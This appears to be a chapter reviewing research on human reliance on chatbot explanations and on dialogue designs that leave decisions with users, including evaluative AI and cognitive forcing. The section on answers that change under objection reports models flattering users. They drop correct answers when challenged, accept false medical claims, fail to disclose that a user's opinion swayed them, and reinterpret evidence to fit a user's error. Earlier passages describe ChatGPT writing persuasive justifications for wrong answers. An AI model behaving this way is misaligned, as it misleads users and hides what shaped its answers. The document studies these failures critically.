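How people react to a chatbot's reasons is a separate matter from whether the reasons are faithful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied people's reactions in two steps. In the first, carried out in June 2024, 16 people thought aloud while each used ChatGPT to answer three questions: a general one, a health or legal one, and a maths problem. They could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases,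 and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those 13. They were as confident in these answers as in those ChatGPT got right.

Participants then answered the same questions again, with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same answer as before in 44 of the 47 repeated cases. In the other three, they changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. Participants had given at least 11 wrong answers the first time, so they corrected at most about a quarter of them. Yet their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only eight.

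The study had no comparison group, and people who have already answered a question may be reluctant to change their minds. With so few cases, the result only suggests that follow-up questions can make people surer without making them more accurate. Checking sources seemed to help more. Participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times across both rounds, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. In one of those seven cases, a participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw from the sources that it had the size of the board wrong.

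The second study was a controlled experiment with 308 people in August 2024. Each participant answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
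|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones when the chatbot gave no explanation or sources. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When answers came with both an explanation and sources, agreement with wrong answers was almost the same as when they came with neither.

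Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. The researchers had not added the contradictions on purpose, so the difference could partly reflect which questions happened to have them.

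The benefit of sources is also limited. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though this may be because more careful people were more likely to click. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, but chatbots sometimes cite sources that do not exist or do not support the claim.

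Theta's explanations were justifications in the same sense as in the example of David's trip, because they gave reasons to believe the answer without describing how the model had reached it. To produce them, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. It did both, and only a quarter of its explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that a reader could catch. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that even untrue explanations can persuade people to accept recommendations.

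Participants could write a follow-up question but never received a reply, so the experiment tested single explanations. The result most relevant to dialogue is in the last column of the table, which shows that a fluent explanation of a wrong answer more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask anything else. Being able to question a chatbot cannot protect users from a mistake if they are satisfied with its first explanation.

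### Answers that change when the user objects

Users who question a chatbot's answer can sometimes expose a mistake. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT whether Tesla's first car appeared before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, checked the individual facts in three more rounds of questions and arrived at the right answer.

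This worked because the participant asked about specific facts. Expressing doubt alone is less useful, because a model may back down whether or not it was right. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no new information lead models to abandon correct answers, and that neither these challenges nor repeating the question corrects wrong answers.

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user responds to every answer with "Are you sure?" If it abandons one in ten of its right answers and corrects one in 20 of its wrong ones, it loses eight right answers and gains one, leaving 73. Of the nine answers it changed, eight had been right. These rates are invented, but whenever a model is more likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones, a change of answer does not confirm that the user's doubt was justified.

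Models can give way even more readily when the user proposes a wrong answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites a study in which models went along with false medical information at rates of up to 100% when users insisted on it. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested this kind of pressure in 1.2 million trials. A model first answered a medical question, and the researchers kept only the trials in which that answer was correct. A simulated user then objected with a false claim, which physicians had checked. This design measures how often pressure leads a model to abandon a correct answer, but it can't show how often an objection leads a model to correct a wrong one.

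Rates from different studies are hard to compare. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), some researchers challenge an answer the model has already given, others put the user's opinion in the original question, and some have no comparison without pressure. In studies without that comparison, some of the changes may be ordinary variation between a model's answers. Giving way is also not always mere compliance, since a model with weak grounds for its first answer has some reason to reconsider. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines how giving way depends on the model's uncertainty about the answer.

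The user would benefit if the model disclosed that her opinion had changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested this with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In 2,034 cases where a hint about the user's opinion had influenced the answer, another language model classified the written reasoning as acknowledging this 54% of the time. A search for set patterns in the text gave 97%. The gap is so large that the true rate is uncertain, and a passing mention of the user's view may not amount to an admission that it determined the answer.

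A model can also change its reasons along with its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists signs of this that evaluators can look for in answers to questions about pictures. In one, the model states the correct answer and then reinterprets the picture to fit the user's mistaken belief. The user then sees what looks like independent evidence for her mistake.

Asking for a critique in a separate chat avoids some of this pressure, because the model isn't responding to a user's opinion or to a challenge to its earlier answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested this approach for detecting illogical shortcuts in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a faulty step in all 13 of its own solutions that researchers had confirmed contained such a shortcut. But it also raised 40 false alarms among the 69 questions checked, so a user who followed its criticism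 would have rejected sound reasoning far more often than faulty reasoning.

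## Dialogues designed to leave the decision with the user

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people had no further questions after a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. Some designers try to prevent this by having the system withhold its conclusion, at least for a while. The system can ask users questions, give evidence for and against their own ideas, or make them decide before they see any advice.

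### Questions in place of conclusions

Suppose someone reads, "Two of my cousins fell ill after a flu jab, so the jab makes people ill." An ordinary AI explanation would be that the argument is invalid because two cases can't establish a general rule. A system that asks questions might reply, "If two people fell ill after a jab, does it follow that the jab was the cause?" The reader then has to work out the answer.

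Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, compared feedback framed as questions, feedback framed as explanations, and no feedback. They report 204 participants, although the MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives 210. People who received questions were better at recognising logically flawed statements than people who received explanations or no feedback, and they felt more need to check other sources.

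The AI in this experiment was always correct. If it had mistaken a sound argument for a flawed one, its question would have encouraged the reader to doubt something true. The reported improvement was also only for flawed statements. A question like "does it follow?" hints that something is wrong, so it could help people catch bad arguments partly by making them suspicious of all arguments.

Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* presents the technique as a possible way to reduce over-reliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

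### Evidence about the user's own idea

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller proposes that decision aids work like Prudence, and calls this approach evaluative AI.

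In his example, a doctor examines a patient's skin lesion. The software highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the software lists the evidence for it: the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds. It also lists the evidence against: the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour. She can then look at the evidence for melanoma before deciding.

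A user would not learn from a counterfactual explanation whether her own alternative was a good one. Miller intends evaluative AI for decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### From a gain to no gain in accuracy

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The software scored each feature of a house, such as its age, by how strongly it pointed to a price class:

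**Weight of evidence** = log (how common the feature is in that price class ÷ how common it is in the other classes)

If 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction but only 20% of the others do, the ratio is 3. Its logarithm is positive, so excellent construction is evidence for a high price. If the ratio were below 1, the logarithm would be negative and the feature would be evidence against a high price.

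One group saw the price class the model recommended and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third group, which represented evaluative AI, saw the evidence about all three classes and no recommendation. The model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
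| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Chose a different answer when the model was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes. The evaluative AI group had a significantly better score than both other groups and took no longer. Le and colleagues describe the first row as over-reliance, but two of the groups never saw a recommendation, so for them the row shows how often people reached the model's wrong answer by themselves or from the evidence.

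The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with the recommendation group, the evaluative AI group chose the model's wrong answers about 21 percentage points less often, but also chose its right answers about 7 points less often. If those rates held, the losses would outweigh the gains with any model that was right more than about 76% of the time. The true break-even point is probably lower, because someone who avoids the model's wrong answer can still pick the other wrong answer.

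Evidence can also mislead people, just as a recommendation can. For one house, the evidence pointed so clearly to a medium price that every participant chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated, for each of four individuals, the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The evaluative AI group could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. Its average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.23, compared with 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.20 for people without AI. These differences were not significant, and four estimates per person are a noisy measure. Still, the evaluative AI group's average was not much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%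 every time.

One reason may be that some people barely used the evidence. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened it for all four individuals. When asked afterwards how they had decided, 55% of this group mentioned at least one characteristic of the individuals, such as age or education, compared with 92% of people without AI. Kornowicz takes this as a sign that they had left some of the thinking to the AI, which evaluative AI is meant to prevent.

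The newest of these experiments, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), measured how much evidence people require before they say yes. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller calculated the threshold for saying yes from how often a person accepted themes that were present (hits) and themes that were absent (false alarms).

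**Threshold** = −½ × (*Z* of the hit rate + *Z* of the false-alarm rate)

*Z* converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Suppose Laura accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones, so her threshold is 0.5. Sergio accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones, so his threshold is −0.5. If half the themes are real, each is right 67% of the time, but Laura misses more real themes and Sergio accepts more false ones.

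Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in this experiment either, but the thresholds did. A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with people working without AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people could explore other interpretations alongside the recommendation, the threshold was still 0.21 lower. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold only 0.09 lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

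Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it is not obviously harmful. People without AI were cautious and tended to miss real themes, so a lower threshold brought them closer to neutral. Whether that is good depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A forensic analyst looking for a suspect could accuse an innocent person by accepting a false match. It is also uncertain whether withholding a recommendation helps, because the true shift in the evidence-only group could be as large as about 0.2, similar to the effect of a recommendation alone.

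Differences in model accuracy may help explain why only one experiment found a gain. The house-price model was right on half of the chosen cases, while the other two systems were right on about 70% to 75%, close to the rough break-even point.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes the user think before she can accept the AI's answer. For example, a bank clerk sees an applicant's details, and the system asks whether she would approve the loan. She enters "refuse". The system then shows that it recommends approval, gives its reasons and asks whether she wants to change her decision. In other versions, she has to request the advice or wait 30 seconds for it.

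Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested these versions in 2021. According to Miller's summary, cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, mainly because people rejected more wrong recommendations, but it did not significantly improve their overall performance. Le and colleagues describe the AI in that study as always correct, but Kornowicz gives its accuracy as 75%. Kornowicz's figure is more plausible, because over-reliance can only be measured if some of the advice is wrong.

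In a later test of a stronger form of cognitive forcing, the second group in the house-price experiment saw an explanation but never the recommendation. This group chose the model's wrong answers less often than the recommendation group did, but it also chose a different answer in 41% of the cases where the model was right. Participants found the evidence hard to interpret without knowing which price it referred to, so they often ignored it and used their own knowledge.

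Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is, on its own, a weak safeguard against over-reliance. Everyone in the loan study did this for each application, yet people who were given explanations still abandoned most of the correct decisions that the AI contradicted. Most experiments on appropriate reliance also have people decide first, so they may underestimate over-reliance among people who see the advice straight away, as most chatbot users do.

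Experts can rely too little on an AI's advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an image before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate.

### Time, effort and liking

Much of the extra time seems to come from reading evidence, whether or not a recommendation accompanies it. In the income experiment, people took 41 seconds per case with only a recommendation, 52 with evaluative AI, and 57 with both a recommendation and evidence. In the word puzzles, people took 49 seconds when they explored the evidence and 29 when they got only a recommendation. An extra 20 seconds matters little for a diagnosis, but it would add more than an hour to a clerk's work on 200 routine applications.

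In the income experiment, people rated their mental effort almost the same with evaluative AI as with a recommendation alone. This may be because the task was short, or because some people skipped the evidence.

A bigger obstacle is that people may like the idea of a demanding adviser but dislike using one. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people whether they would rather consult Bluster or Prudence, only three chose Bluster. But people who used cognitive forcing in Buçinca's experiment liked it least of the designs they tried, even though it was more effective at reducing over-reliance.

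### A Socratic chatbot tested on four students

*Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) reports that a dialogue without advice was pleasant to use and good for trust in a pilot trial from September 2026. The researchers built CASELy, a chatbot that helps students reflect on their emotions and social skills. A student writes how she would respond to a difficult situation at university, and the software gives her feedback. The chatbot then asks one question at a time, using only what she has written. If she wrote that she would stay silent after a teammate took credit for her work, it might ask what she would hope to achieve by staying silent. It ends with a summary in her own words and does not tell her what to do.

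The trial had four participants, three who used the dialogue and one who did not. On a questionnaire that runs from −3 to 3, the three rated their experience at 1.50 on average and the fourth rated it at 0. A comparison with one person is too little to establish that the dialogue improved the experience.

Hassan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the design supports calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, but they measured neither. The dialogue gave participants no right or wrong advice to accept or reject, and the only results are the experience ratings and interviews. Withholding advice prevents people from following bad advice from the dialogue, but also from benefiting from good advice.

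Some of the interview quotes suggest the opposite of what the paper takes them to show. One student said of the chatbot that, whether or not you think correctly, "he tells you that you think correctly". The paper lists this as evidence that the chatbot does not flatter people, although it sounds like a description of flattery. Another student spoke of "talking with someone real", which the paper treats as a sign that users recognised the system's limits. The system also gave some advice, since its feedback before the dialogue included areas for improvement and suggested exercises.

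### A product advisor that users liked but did not always understand

In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (July 2026), Schott, Hienert and Kern observed seven people using a chatbot to choose a laptop. The chatbot turned their requests into criteria such as price and storage, and a separate program ranked the laptops. Users could press a "Why this ranking?" button to see how well up to three laptops met the criteria. Satisfaction was high, and six of the seven said they would use or try such an advisor, mostly to save time or effort.

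Yet the button led to the most severe of the seven usability problems, which affected four people. The explanation showed the exact penalties the program had calculated for each laptop, but these numbers did not help these users judge the ranking. One participant couldn't tell why a laptop had a price penalty of 34%. The program had also marked a laptop down for its storage, although this participant had never asked for a particular amount.

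Four people wanted more control or answers better suited to their request. One asked for filters like those on Amazon, and another wanted to sort the laptops by price. Filters let buyers set their own limits and immediately see which laptops remain, while a chatbot first has to interpret their request. Schott and colleagues propose combining filters with a chatbot. Health workers who tried a chatbot and a dashboard made a similar suggestion.

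The study had no comparison group and did not check whether people chose suitable laptops, so it can't show whether the advisor improved their decisions. But it shows that people can be satisfied with an advisor without understanding its reasons. Two participants wondered whether a commercial version would steer them towards more expensive models, and high satisfaction would not rule that out.

### Feeling empowered and being empowered

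European insurance law aims to enable customers to make an informed decision, but research on robo-advisor customers often uses "empowerment" to mean something different. Wang and colleagues used a statistical model to relate customers' perceptions to their behaviour, and found that customers felt more empowered when they saw the robo-advisor as explainable, human-like, well suited to the task and backed by a reputable brand. Customers who felt more empowered tended to have a better experience of the service, and those with a better experience were more likely to adopt its recommendations and keep using it.

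A strong brand and a human-like manner may make a client feel capable, but they don't help her judge whether a plan suits her. In the model, adoption is also the desired result. A client who merely feels empowered may be more likely to accept an unsuitable plan, while one who is empowered to make an informed decision should be more likely to refuse it.

A more direct test of empowerment is whether people decide better on their own after using the system. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why the AI's choice was different. For a loan, the explanation might be that most people would refuse this applicant because she has no credit history, but her steady job and the small size of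 the loan outweigh that. Compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, these explanations improved people's independent decisions without making their AI-assisted decisions less accurate.

These explanations accompanied the AI's own choice, so a system can strengthen a user's judgement without withholding its conclusion. They relied on a guess about the user's reasoning, but a dialogue could ask the user what it was. The criteria-checking loan chatbot used people's own reasons and still did not reduce over-reliance, but that experiment did not test whether users became better at judging loans without it.
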